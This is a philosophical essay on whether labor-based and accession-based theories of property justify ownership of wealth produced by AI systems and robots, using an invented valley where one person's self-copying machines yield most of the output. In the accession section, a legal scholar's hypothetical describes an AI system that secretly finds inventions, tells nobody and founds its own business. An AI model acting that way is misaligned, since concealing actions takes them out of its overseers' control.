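# Who may claim wealth that no one worked for: theories of property when AI systems do the production

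## What an owner claims, and what changes when work stops earning

Property is the general term for rules about who may use things, who decides what happens to them, and who receives what they yield. Under private property, the rules assign each thing to a particular person, family or firm. Philosophers have argued since Plato and Aristotle over what could justify this, and many of the best-known arguments start from work. In the seventeenth century, Locke held that a person who joins labor to something unowned comes to own it. People still use versions of this idea to explain why a paycheck belongs to whoever earned it.

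People developed these arguments when almost everything useful took someone's effort to produce. AI systems and robots may end that. If machines did nearly all production, no one would have worked for most new wealth, and anyone who claimed it would need either a different justification or an argument that the old one also covers such wealth.

A society needs property rules of some kind to avoid endless fights over things, but that need does not by itself justify private property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) explains. Under common property, a park or a grazing meadow stays open to everyone. Under collective property, the community as a whole decides how to use a resource, as it does with military bases. Under private property, the owner decides alone. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who owns a steel factory. She may close it in her own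 interest even if the closure ruins the town, and if her employees occupy the plant to keep it running, she can call the police, who will evict them at public expense. Private property therefore constantly needs public justification, because it lets individuals decide how to use scarce resources without regard to other people's needs and backs those decisions with public force.

### Ownership as a bundle of rights

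A landlord with a mortgage, a landlord without one and a patent holder are all owners, but they have different rights over what they own. Since the legal philosopher Tony Honoré wrote about ownership in 1961, many theorists have described it as a bundle of separable rights. For a tangible thing, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession (so everyone else has a duty to keep off), a power to permit others to do what would otherwise be trespass, and a power to transfer the whole title. Honoré's list was longer and had separate entries for managing the thing and taking its income.

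Lawyers often separate these rights. One person can own a forest while a neighbor holds a right to take timber from it, and the neighbor keeps that right even if the forest gets a new owner. In a family trust, the trustee decides how to invest and the beneficiaries get the proceeds. The trust separates an *income right*, the right to what an asset yields, from a *control right*, the right to decide what is done with it. This is the division that matters most for automated production. A government could send every citizen an equal share of what the country's robots earn and still let one company decide what the robots do. It could also take over those decisions and leave the company its profits. An argument that justifies a claim to the income may not justify a claim to control, so it makes sense to test every theory of property on both.

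Some theorists reject the idea that property is a bundle of rights. They hold that it is a relation between a person and a thing, as ordinary speech suggests, and some add that talk of a divisible bundle hides how much ownership matters to a free society. Others accept the bundle but disagree about whether the most important right in it is the right to exclude or the power to set the agenda for how a resource is used. What follows doesn't depend on who is right about the word "ownership", because in practice different people do hold different rights over the same thing. But the dispute is a good reason not to treat a right to income as a small version of ownership, since someone who receives a monthly payment from machines that another person directs is closer to a pensioner than to an owner.

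### How people come to own things

A person can come to own something by *original appropriation*, which means making private property of a thing nobody privately owned, for example by picking wild fruit or fencing open land. A person can also acquire a thing by *transfer*, through a purchase, gift or bequest. Under another rule, which lawyers call *accession*, a person owns what comes out of things they already own, so the farmer who owns the tree owns the apples. Accession is the obvious rule for an owner of robots to cite to claim what the robots produce.

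Transfer and accession only pass along ownership that already exists. If the seller had no right to the land, the buyer gets none (leaving aside legal rules that protect honest buyers), and someone holding a stolen tree has no better right to its apples than to the tree. Every robot can be traced back to ore, land or fuel that somebody once took from nature. So a complete defense of the robot owner's title has to include some defense of original appropriation, even if that happened centuries ago and nobody remembers it.

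Once a society has assigned objects to owners, the owners can transfer them by sale, gift or inheritance, which may spread wealth widely or concentrate it in a few hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is part of the logic of private property that nobody is responsible for the overall distribution. Wages have softened this, because a person who inherits nothing can still work for pay and buy property. Without wages, the starting distribution of property matters far more.

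On one common view, the labor a wage earner sells is also property. *Self-ownership* is the claim that each person has the same rights over their own body and powers that an owner has over a thing. A self-owner may refuse to work, name a price for working, and object to being used as a tool for other people's purposes. Self-ownership alone does not give anyone a right to soil, metal or sunlight, so theorists who want to derive such a right from it need a further argument.

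In 1848, John Stuart Mill wrote that private property implied only each person's right to their own faculties, to what they can produce with them, to whatever they can get for them in a fair market, and to give all this away. He added that passing property to the children of someone who left no will might be a good or bad arrangement, but did not follow from this principle. If nobody would pay for human faculties because machines did the same jobs for less, a person who owned nothing else would still have every right in Mill's account but would earn nothing from them.

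### Before anyone owned anything

What an appropriator owes others depends on the moral status of natural resources before the appropriation. Philosophers have described that status in four main ways. Each is an account of what people owe one another over natural resources before any law or contract, not a hypothesis about history. The differences are easiest to see in the case of someone who wants to fence an open field.

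| Before private property, the field is... | What this means | What the fencer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| unowned | No one has a property right in it | No one's permission, though there may be conditions to meet, such as leaving enough for others |
| commonly owned | Everyone has a right to use it | A justification that holds up toward all the co-owners |
| jointly owned | Anyone's use requires the consent of all the owners | Everyone's agreement, since each person has a veto |
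| subject to equal shares | Each person has a claim to an equal part of its value | Payment to the others for what the private holding takes |

These terms are easy to confuse. A city park is common property in the lawyer's sense because a legal system made it so, whereas common ownership as a starting point is supposed to hold even where no legal system exists. Joint ownership resembles collective property, but a community normally decides how to use collective property by majority or through officials, while any joint owner can block all the others.

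### The share of income that work earns

The *labor share* is the fraction of total income paid for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital and natural resources. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, gives the clearest recent statement of the idea that the labor share could fall toward zero. It revisits Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next. Trammell and Patel count everything productive besides labor as capital, and put its historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40 percent, which leaves 60 to 80 percent for work. Natural resources alone account for about 5 percent of income worldwide.

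They argue that labor has kept so much of total income because tools need people to use them. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers, who are scarce, earn more. They compare capital owners to a few families who own all the oases in a desert. A family that digs a new well gets richer, but if every family keeps digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that the families' combined income falls and everyone else benefits. Robots that can do any job break this pattern because they do not need people to work with them. Additional robots therefore stay useful, and their owners' share of income rises toward 100%.

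Textbook economics has a formula for where the switch happens. Write K for capital, L for labor and σ for the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. In competitive markets, if σ stays constant,

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labor income}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where c is a constant. Start with capital earning a third of all income, a ratio of 1 to 2, and then quadruple the capital per worker. If σ is one half, the exponent is −1, the ratio drops to 1 to 8, and capital's share shrinks to about 11 percent. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, the ratio doubles to 1 to 1, and capital takes 50 percent. For any σ above 1, more capital per worker means a smaller labor share, with no floor above zero.

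The evidence suggests that capital has so far complemented labor more than it has replaced it. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. They think Piketty was therefore wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

Wages can still provide a decent living when labor's share of income is near zero, if total income is large enough. But no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same job. If that cost falls below what a person needs to live on, people who own nothing but their labor cannot support themselves by working.

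The assumption most open to doubt is that machines will replace people at *every* task. Buyers may want some things from a human being, such as a nurse to sit with a dying parent or a football team to support. As everything else gets cheaper, people could spend more of their income on these. Trammell and Patel accept that labor's share of income could even rise if labor stays a bottleneck for some important goods, but they doubt it will, because automating all work would be so valuable. Firms therefore have good reason to try, but that does little to show they would succeed where the customer is paying for the human. If people spent a fifth of their income on such services, the labor share might be near a fifth. Even then, about four fifths of all income would go to owners, and the question of what entitles them to it would remain.

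Ownership is also spread much less widely than the ability to work. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income went to owners of capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be roughly as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel expect income to be even more unequal than that, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which don't help make or run robots.

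Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models who receives the income from AI labor but leaves open who is entitled to it. The paper starts from the premise that when AI takes over a truck driver's or a lawyer's job, the wage goes to whoever controls the AI. In the model, AI replaces all human labor at once, and each household's share of the AI labor is proportional to its wealth raised to a power λ. With λ at 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each one an AI worker to replace its lost earnings. With λ at 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice the AI labor, and with λ at 2 it gets four times as much. Maresca uses 1 as the baseline, suspects the true value may be well above it, and deliberately leaves out whether markets or politics would set it. Changing λ changes how claims on the AI are divided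 without changing what the AI can do, and a theory of property is needed to settle that division.

None of this has happened yet. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so 96 of every 100 people in the labor force had work. That rate makes the labor market look somewhat stronger than it was. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that it fell because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million over the year, while employers cut 6,000 jobs in the month.

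The range of jobs that machines can do is changing much faster. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made up of real freelance projects. The test contains 240 projects worth $144,000 altogether, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to its developer, Anthropic, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

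The 41.3% figure comes from a selected sample of remote projects, and a job is more than a series of projects. The figure therefore does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, a reading Hinchcliffe (2026) explicitly warns against in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

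### Ada's valley

Real economies mix wages, rents, patents, taxes and old injustices, so it is hard to see which of them an argument depends on. An invented case separates them. A hundred people live in a valley, and each gathers 10 units of food and materials a year. One of them, Ada, builds machines that repair and copy themselves. She fences off nine tenths of the land, where the machines produce 90,000 units a year with no human work. The other 99 people gather on the remaining tenth and get 1 unit each a year.

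| Units per year | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 10 | 90,000 |
| Each of the other 99 | 10 | 1 |
| Whole valley | 1,000 | 90,099 |

The valley produces about 90 times as much as before, and Ada holds 99.9 percent of it. Everyone else has lost nine tenths of their income. Bringing all 99 of them back to 10 units a year would take 891 units, just under 1 percent of what the machines yield annually. An equal division would give each person about 901. Since there is enough for everyone, scarcity cannot settle who may claim the output.

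The 99 are as good at gathering as before. If the valley is equally rich throughout, a tenth of it gave about 100 units when everyone roamed freely, and it gives 99 now. They are poorer because of the fence, not because the machines outcompeted them. An argument that works against Ada's fence may therefore not work against an employer who replaces staff with software and encloses nothing.

Ada didn't buy the land from anyone, since nobody held it as private property, so any title she has to it must rest on original appropriation. She made the first machines herself. Those machines and their successors produced the later ones on land she had fenced, so her claim to the later ones would have to rest on accession. The example leaves open whether the valley was unowned, commonly owned, jointly owned or subject to equal shares before she arrived, because the theories disagree about it. It also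 leaves open whether income and control go together. The 99 might have a claim to some of the output but no say over the machines, or the reverse. Who may claim the 90,000 units, and who may decide what the machines do next?

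## Whether mixing labor with things can justify ownership when machines do the work

Ada needs a title to both the land she fenced and the 90,000 units a year that her machines produce on it. The best-known argument she could try is in Chapter V of Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke assumed that God gave the earth to everyone in common, and he wanted to show how one person could still come to own part of it without asking all the others. His example is a man who gathers acorns under an oak. The acorns are clearly his by the time he has digested them, and Locke asks whether they became his then or earlier, when he ate them, boiled them, carried them home or picked them up. He concludes that they became the man's when he picked them up, because if that did not make them his, nothing later could have. He adds that a man would have starved if he had needed to wait for the consent of all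 mankind.

As a list of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Every person owns their own person.
2. So every person owns the labor of their body and the work of their hands.
3. Someone who takes a thing out of the state in which nature left it joins their labor to it.
4. No one else can have a right to a thing once a person has joined their own labor to it, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others.
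5. So the person who first labors on a thing in its natural state owns it.

The argument depends most on premise 4. An acorn is gone once someone has eaten it, but a field remains, and other people may still want to cross it or pick what grows there. According to *Locke on Property* (2022), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, Locke therefore has to explain how labor both ends the rights everyone else had in the thing and gives them a new duty to leave it alone.

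Machines cause a problem one step earlier, at premise 3, because Ada's machines, not Ada, take things out of their natural state. Premises 1 and 2 don't make the machines' work hers, because she owns her labor by owning her body, and the machines are not part of her body. She might own their work because she owns the machines, but that would be accession, a different argument that doesn't require anyone to labor.

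### Why labor might matter

Locke never quite explains why joining labor to a thing should make it the laborer's property. Widerquist (2010), in *Lockean Theories of Property*, counts at least five possible justifications in Locke's chapter on property, and warns that refuting one does not refute the others. One rests on the benefit to other people, and another on the appropriator's need to eat. The other three, along with a later proposal by the philosopher A. John Simmons, treat the labor itself as the reason for ownership.

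On a literal reading of Locke, a gatherer owns his labor and mixes it with the acorns he gathers, so anyone who then takes the acorns also takes his labor.

Locke also thought that labor made things valuable. His "very modest" estimate was that nine tenths of the useful products of the earth are the effects of labor, and he thought a full accounting would put the figure for most things at ninety-nine hundredths. An acre of English wheat was worth five pounds a year, or 1,200 pence, while he guessed that an equally fertile acre in America gave its inhabitants less than a penny's worth. He attributed the whole difference to labor, including the work of the plowman and of the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plow and the mill. If labor makes nearly all of a thing's value, letting the laborer keep the whole thing seems to give him little more than the value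 he added.

On a third reading, ownership is a matter of desert, and people earn it by their toil. Locke writes that a man who covets a field his neighbor has improved, when equally good land is still free, wants "the benefit of another's Pains". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea in Locke, that someone who passed up the chance to develop a resource is in a poor position to complain when another person takes it.

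Simmons suggests that we think of labor as the practice of bringing external objects into line with our plans and intentions, rather than as a substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* explains that, on his view, people have a right to secure their subsistence and to govern themselves, and private property helps them do both by making them more independent. Eric Mack, in an essay for Liberty Fund (2013), likewise ties Locke's property rights to each individual's entitlement to pursue their own ends in their own way. On this reading, how hard the work was matters much less than whether it carried out somebody's plan.

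### Tomato juice and wet cement

The most famous objection to Locke's labor-mixing argument comes from Robert Nozick, who was broadly on Locke's side. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines pouring a can of tomato juice that he owns into the sea, where it spreads evenly through the water, and asks whether he now owns the sea or has just wasted his juice. He questions why mixing what I own with what I don't own should make me the owner of both, when I could just as easily lose what I had.

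The libertarian writer George H. Smith calls Nozick's example sophistical, because tomato juice isn't labor and Locke was not talking about molecules. More importantly, he argues, people can exercise their right to preserve themselves only through labor, so they can't simply lose whatever they work on. That is a good reason for the laborer to get *something*, but it doesn't settle how much, and the sea is a ridiculous thing to claim mainly because it is so large compared with the can. Ada's claim is also large compared with her labor. Alejandra Mancilla's *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea* turns Nozick's example against breeders who claim to own genetically modified organisms. These organisms resemble Ada's machines more closely than tomato juice does, because they also make copies of themselves.

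Simmons has raised a more practical worry about where the mixing stops. A farmer who fences and plants a cornfield never touches the ground between the furrows, so other people might be free to cart it away. Smith answers from section 45 of the *Second Treatise*, where Locke says that labor begins the title to land and communities later settle its bounds by agreement. That answer seems fine for furrows but is risky for Ada, because if agreement decides how far her title reaches, the other 99 people in the valley have a say in it.

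Waldron's deeper objection, in "Two Worries about Mixing One's Labour", is that the phrase makes no sense. A cook who mixes an egg into batter has two ingredients and does something to them. A farmer who works a field has only one ingredient, the field. His labor is what he does to the field, so it can't also be the second ingredient. Actions also don't last in the way ingredients do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object may have its shape because of what I did, but that doesn't mean my action is still present in it. Waldron's other worry is that even if labor could be mixed into a thing, this wouldn't obviously give anyone a right to the thing, since a man who drops his ham sandwich into a vat of wet cement does not come to own the cement.

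*The Metaphysics of Locke's Labour View* (2011) defends the idea of mixing labor with things as coherent, but concedes that this takes "strange metaphysical moves". Simmons's account assumes less, because if labor is purposeful activity, it doesn't have to be inside the acorn. But then the value of carrying out one's purposes, rather than the image of mixing, has to explain why the laborer gets a title. The encyclopedia concludes that mixing is rhetoric that strengthens other arguments for private property, not an argument in its own right, and that seems correct. The philosopher Van der Vossen writes in Liberty Fund's *John Locke on Commercial Society* (2021) that "metaphors aren't arguments", though he also thinks Locke was right that it matters that the labor is *ours*.

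The value reading avoids the metaphysical trouble, but it doesn't explain why someone who adds value to a thing should own the whole thing and not just the added value. Widerquist notes that many authors have raised this objection. He suggests Locke may have thought that no tax system could separate the added value from the natural value, and that the natural value was too small to matter anyway. Marx, in notes now in his *Economic Works (1861-1863)*, instead read Locke as committed to the view that any usefulness that cannot be attributed to labor is a gift of nature, and therefore common property.

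Locke's arithmetic is also flawed, because he measures labor's contribution by subtraction. Without husbandry, the value of the English acre falls from 1,200 pence to about a penny, so he concludes that labor made almost all of it. But without the acre, the farmer grows no wheat, so by the same method the land made all of it. The two contributions add up to almost 200 percent. Subtraction cannot divide a product between two things that are each nearly useless without the other, so Locke's nine tenths does not measure what the laborer is owed.

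### When human labor goes to zero

Ada's fenced land yielded 900 units when everyone gathered on it, and it now yields 90,000. This increase is close to Locke's guess that cultivated land produced nearly a hundred times as much as wild land. His method would attribute 99% of the output to labor. But he divides output only between nature and labor, and a machine working by itself is neither a gift of nature nor a person working.

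Suppose Ada still spends ten minutes every morning telling the machines what to make. Later she stops, and the machines also select the products. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a small commercial version of the later stage, a newsletter business that could run indefinitely with automated distribution and payments and no human oversight.

Literal mixing gives Ada a claim to almost nothing, even while she is giving her morning instructions. She never touches the output, so her labor can't be mixed with it. The value reading also fails if we take it as Locke did, because the machines now do the work that makes the land a hundred times more productive. The argument from desert is weaker still. Ten minutes of talking takes little effort, while the other 99 people still gather all day and now get 1 unit a year for it. If effort earned title, they would have a better claim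 than she does.

Simmons's reading can still justify ownership when machines do the work, up to a point. Someone who directs a machine is bringing the world into line with their intentions. Ada's machines carry out her plan, much as crops in a planted field grow according to a farmer's, and it hardly matters that she isn't tired afterward. This is the best defense of labor-based property under automated production.

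For Locke, labor both gave people a title and limited how much they could take, because "No Mans Labour could subdue, or appropriate all". But if an instruction to a machine counts as labor, Ada can appropriate nine tenths of the valley with one sentence, and she could do the same to the seabed. This reading therefore needs another limit. Simmons's own premises provide one, since he holds that property matters because it makes people independent, and Ada's holding leaves the other 99 people little choice but to accept her terms. He similarly faults Locke for underestimating how far wage labor would make the poor depend on the rich. People who can't even sell their labor are in a weaker position than those workers.

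The premise of this reading also fails once the machines choose for themselves what to make. Ada may still want the machines to make her rich, but Simmons describes labor as an activity, and having a wish that the machines happen to fulfill is not an activity.

According to a reply in the same Liberty Fund discussion (2021), Van der Vossen argues that property rights are justified because they will let people enjoy the fruits of their labor in the future, not because someone mixed labor with a thing in the past. This avoids the problems raised by the tomato juice and cement examples, since nobody has to trace who worked on what. But it depends even more heavily on labor, because a rule that protects the fruits of future work protects nothing if nobody is going to work.

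### Whether using AI is a kind of work

Human labor may be changing form rather than disappearing. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, calls AI a "new modality of labor" and applies Locke's passage on mixing labor with things to it. People increasingly tailor AI tools to their values, dreams and professional goals, and agents may soon have access to users' emails, texts and files. Frazier argues that the more of themselves people put into a tool, the more it becomes their property, and the higher the bar should be for government interference with it.

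Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calls the essay "deliberately incomplete", and its gaps matter here. Locke's argument is about things in their natural state, but an AI model already belongs to the company that built it when a customer first opens it. A tenant who redecorates a flat doesn't come to own the building, however much labor they put in. At most, the customer could claim what they added, such as their instructions and records.

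It is also unclear how much labor Frazier's best example involves. When an agent reads ten years of someone's email and adapts to that person, the software does the adapting and the user contributes permission. Privacy or consent may be a good reason to give the user rights over the result, but Locke's passage about the work of our hands adds little to that argument.

Frazier argues mainly against government interference, and the essay is stronger there. A right to use a tool without arbitrary interference is one of the rights that make up ownership, and Simmons's concern with self-government supports it fairly directly. But this has no bearing on who gets the income from a fleet of machines. If anything, Frazier's argument would favor the many people who use AI over the few who own it, because the users do the personalizing.

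Copyright lawyers have debated this in more detail. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) applies Locke to people who generate images with AI and concludes that their labor entitles them only to what they made, which is the prompts and any separate edits. The model turns the idea into a particular picture, so a right to the whole picture would far exceed the user's labor. *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) reports the opposing view that choosing the words, refining them repeatedly and picking the best result take initiative, taste and effort.

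These positions are closer than they look, because they mostly describe different users. A theory that rewards labor ought to treat someone who spends a week rejecting drafts differently from someone who types nine words and accepts the first picture. But the user's claim to ownership shrinks as machines get better at guessing what people want, and machines can also do the selecting. Under the labor argument, Ada's ten minutes a morning entitle her to roughly what ten minutes of good judgment are worth.

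### Machines as stored labor

Whatever Ada does now, she built the first machines by hand. She can argue that a machine is earlier labor stored in a tool, so the income from it is a delayed reward for that labor. Locke gives her some support, since he counts the work of everyone who made the plow and the mill as part of the labor that goes into a loaf of bread. It would be odd to count the plowmaker's work and ignore hers.

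The difficulty is that her machines build their own successors. Leave raw materials aside, and suppose that each generation gets half its value from the generation before it and half from new work by machines. Let $h_n$ be the share of the *n*th generation's value that comes from human labor. For the first machines $h_0 = 1$, and after that

$$h_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{n-1} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

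The share falls to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and by the tenth generation it is 1/1,024, a little under 0.1 percent. The choice of one half is arbitrary, so other assumptions are worth testing.

| Generation | Half of the value carries over | Nine tenths carries over | Half carries over, and people add 1 percent each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% | 14.3% |
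| 10 | 0.1% | 34.9% | 2.1% |

If nine tenths of the human share carries over from each generation to the next, the share still falls below 0.1 percent after 66 generations. Only new human work stops the decline. If half carries over and people add 1 percent of each generation's value, the share settles at 2 percent, the solution of $h = \tfrac{1}{2}h + 0.01$.

The labor argument credits people for work they do, so Ada can't keep the human share at 100 percent forever by tracing every later machine back to the ones she made. That would count causes instead of labor, and by the same method her own work would belong to whoever raised her, and theirs to the generation before that. Locke counts the toil of the people who broke the oxen as part of the labor in bread, but he doesn't credit the plowman's labor to the plowman's mother. If Ada wants credit for what her machines do because they are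 *her* machines, she is relying on accession again.

Whether Ada's shrinking share matters depends on why labor was supposed to count. On the literal reading, the amount seems irrelevant, since a farmer gets the whole field by doing a little digging. A thousandth part might therefore be enough for Ada to own a tenth-generation machine. But if a neighbor once helped carry the ore, his labor is in the machine too, so by the same rule each of them would own all of it. If traces of labor don't count, Ada has no claim to the machine, and her labor is lost like the tomato juice poured into the sea.

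On the value reading, the claim is proportional to labor's share of the output. If the current machines are ten generations old, that share is 1/1,024, or about 88 of the 90,000 units produced each year. This is nearly nine times what Ada used to gather, but no human labor accounts for the other 89,912 units.

Desert works differently, because what a person deserves for an effort depends on the effort and not on its share of anything. Suppose Ada spent a full year making the first machines, when she could have gathered 10 units instead. A reward of a hundred times that for her cleverness would be 1,000 units, which her machines produce in about four days. She may deserve more than this, since invention is risky and most inventors fail, but a reward for a finite piece of work is finite and doesn't keep growing just because the machines do.

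The dilution objection is weakest against Simmons's reading. If the machines copy Ada's design faithfully ten times, the design is still hers and can still serve her plans, however little of her effort remains in the tenth copy. Her claim would weaken if each generation of machines redesigned the next for reasons of its own, because the machines would then reflect less of her purposes as well as less of her labor.

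She might also say that her real contribution was the idea, which copying doesn't diminish, and that without her there would be no machines. But that is true only until someone else would have built them. If a neighbor was five years behind her, the difference she made is five years of machine output. That is a lot, but it doesn't justify a permanent title.

### What labor gives Ada

Ada has a good claim to the first machines, but her claim to the land is already weaker. Locke allowed a man as much land as he "Tills, Plants, Improves, Cultivates, and can use the Product of", but Ada has put up a fence and let the machines do the tilling.

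Suppose we credit Ada with every unit of increased output, as though she had done the machines' work herself. If people own only the value they add, she still has no title to the 900 units the fenced land yielded before. If those units belong equally to all 100 people in the valley, the other 99 may claim 891 of them, exactly enough to restore their old incomes. A strict Lockean would put the figure somewhat lower, because the 900 units were never purely a gift of nature; somebody had to gather them. Even so, the most favorable version of the labor argument doesn't let Ada keep all the output.

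The argument may also have always been weaker on income than on control. Dimond (2015), in *Uncomfortable Bedfellows*, a master's thesis on Locke and libertarianism, argues that Locke's theory supports rights to use and possess a thing but cannot justify natural rights to transfer it or draw income from it. Many libertarians would object that it is strange to say a farmer owns his corn if he may eat it but not sell it. For automated production, though, Dimond's conclusion fits how the other readings fared. Simmons's reading, which held up longest, is about directing things according to one's own plans. It gives Ada a reason to keep deciding what some of the machines do, as long as she really decides and the others keep enough independence to pursue their own plans, but almost no reason to keep 90,000 units a year. To claim those, she would have to argue that whatever a machine makes belongs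 to its owner, instead of appealing to her own work.

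## Whether owning the machines means owning what they make

Car workers don't own the cars they build, and few people think this is theft. The firm bought the steel and paid the wages, so it owns the cars. Ada can claim her 90,000 units in the same way, and more simply, because she has no wages to pay. She argues that she acquired the machines and materials justly, and that whoever owns everything that goes into a product owns the product. This argument doesn't depend on anyone having worked, so her claim is just as strong without human labor.

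The argument that owning the machines means owning what they make has two premises. The first is about history, and Ada's fence makes it doubtful. The second is that whoever owns the inputs owns the output, which sounds so obvious that people who rely on it seldom argue for it.

### The horse and the servant

Locke's argument about labor relies on the idea that owning a thing means owning what it produces. He writes that the grass his horse eats, the turf his servant cuts and the ore he digs himself all become his, and he attributes all three to "the labour that was mine". Only the ore fits that description. The servant owned the labor that cut the turf but, as Locke explains later in the book, sold it for wages, so the master gets the turf by contract. The horse made no contract and had no labor of its own to sell, so its owner gets the grass only because he owns the horse.

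Ada's machines are like Locke's horse. His passage about the horse is the best text for her case, because he seems to allow that a man may own something on which neither he nor anyone he paid has worked. But it doesn't fully support her claim. Locke is writing about places where he has a right in common with others, and English commoners couldn't put as many animals as they liked on the common. They were usually limited to the number their own farms could feed through the winter. Owning a horse settled who got the grass it ate, but not how many horses a person could graze. The same question applies to machines that copy themselves, because their number, like a herd's, keeps growing until somebody sets a limit.

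### What accession covers

The old legal rule of accession covers much more than horses and apples. The legal scholar Frank Fagan collects examples in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. Following the property theorist Thomas Merrill, he holds that a new resource belongs to whoever owns the existing resource it is most prominently connected to. Social norms determine which connections count as prominent. Three of his examples are relevant to the valley.

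| What is new | Who owns it under accession | In Ada's valley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A calf | The owner of the cow | Ada owns the machines that her machines build |
| A crop | The owner of the soil | The output goes to whoever owns the land |
| Goods made from two people's inputs | The owner of the more valuable input | The answer depends on whether the land or the machines are worth more |

If Ada owns the land as well as the machines, all three rules favor her. If the land belongs to all 100 people, the rule for calves still favors her, but the rule for crops favors them. So Ada still needs a separate title to the land.

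Accession avoids the problem of dilution, because a calf's calf belongs to the farmer as fully as the first calf did. Fagan accepts this even for distant descendants. If a company writes a program in 2025 and that program generates another a century later, he would give the second program to the company, provided the company still exists and someone can trace the connection.

In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent, Inc. owns an AI system, Orphan AI, that looks for gaps between existing patents. Parent instructs it to make a profit. The system finds several inventions, tells nobody, sets up a business called Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on them. Current law probably doesn't allow a lasting company with no people in charge, so Fagan supposes that the law has changed. He thinks Parent owns Orphan, Inc. and its profits, whereas the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested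 that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent created without instructions. If nobody can trace an AI system to an owner, Fagan would give ownership to the first party to gain access to it and take custody, with bounties where people would otherwise have too little reason to do this. But if the system runs on a server that only one person uses, he would give it to that person.

Fagan concedes that AI fits none of the traditional categories. Unlike a calf, which needs its mother, Orphan AI can operate far from its creator and need not resemble anything its creator made. He thinks the best analogy is the rule for combined goods, and argues that Parent made the more valuable contribution because Orphan AI depends entirely on having been created. But that dependence is a poor measure of contribution, since a plowman also depends entirely on having been born, and his mother gets no credit for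 his plowing.

His better argument, about consequences, is that owners maintain what they own and answer for the harm it does, and that ownerless AI systems that paid no tax could undercut the businesses that did. These are good reasons to assign an owner, but they don't justify letting the owner keep all the income, because even with a 90 percent tax on the output, someone would still maintain the machines and answer for them.

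### Entitlement without a maker

Ada might prefer a title that doesn't depend on its consequences, because people can change a useful rule once it stops being useful. Nozick offers her one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In his view, a holding is just if its owner acquired it justly from nature or received it justly from someone who was entitled to it, however much other people have. He rejects the idea that society has a pile of goods to divide, because "things come into the world already attached to people having entitlements over them".

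This is a fair warning against starting by dividing 90,000 by 100. But Nozick's principles cover taking things from nature, transferring them and correcting past injustices, and making a new thing is none of these. He adds in passing that whoever makes something, having bought or contracted for all the other resources used in the process, is entitled to it. That principle requires a maker. Somebody owns the machines in Ada's valley, but after she stops giving instructions, it isn't clear that any *person* makes anything.

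A follower of Nozick could say that whoever owns all the inputs is entitled to the output, regardless of who or what made it. This is plausible, mainly because nobody else seems to have a better claim. But the land is one of the inputs, and Nozick held that entitlement depends on how property was acquired, so the other 99 people have a reason to ask how the owner got the land.

### Why copyright law refuses

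Under US copyright law, owning a machine does not mean owning everything it produces. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner, but the US Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Millett (2025), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. She pointed out that the act ties the length of a copyright to the author's life and lets the author's surviving spouse or children inherit certain rights, which makes little sense for a machine.

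Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argues in part that Thaler owns the copyright by accession, as the owner of a cow owns her calf. Abbott quotes a ruling attributed to a sixth-century Irish king: "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy". In the traditional story, the king ruled against the monk who had copied the book by hand, so accession prevailed over labor there too. Patently-O's *Human Authorship Requirement for AI-Generated Works* (2025) describes the accession argument as novel in copyright law. The Supreme Court declined the case without comment on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The appeals court's decision therefore remains in force, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on Thaler's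 arguments.

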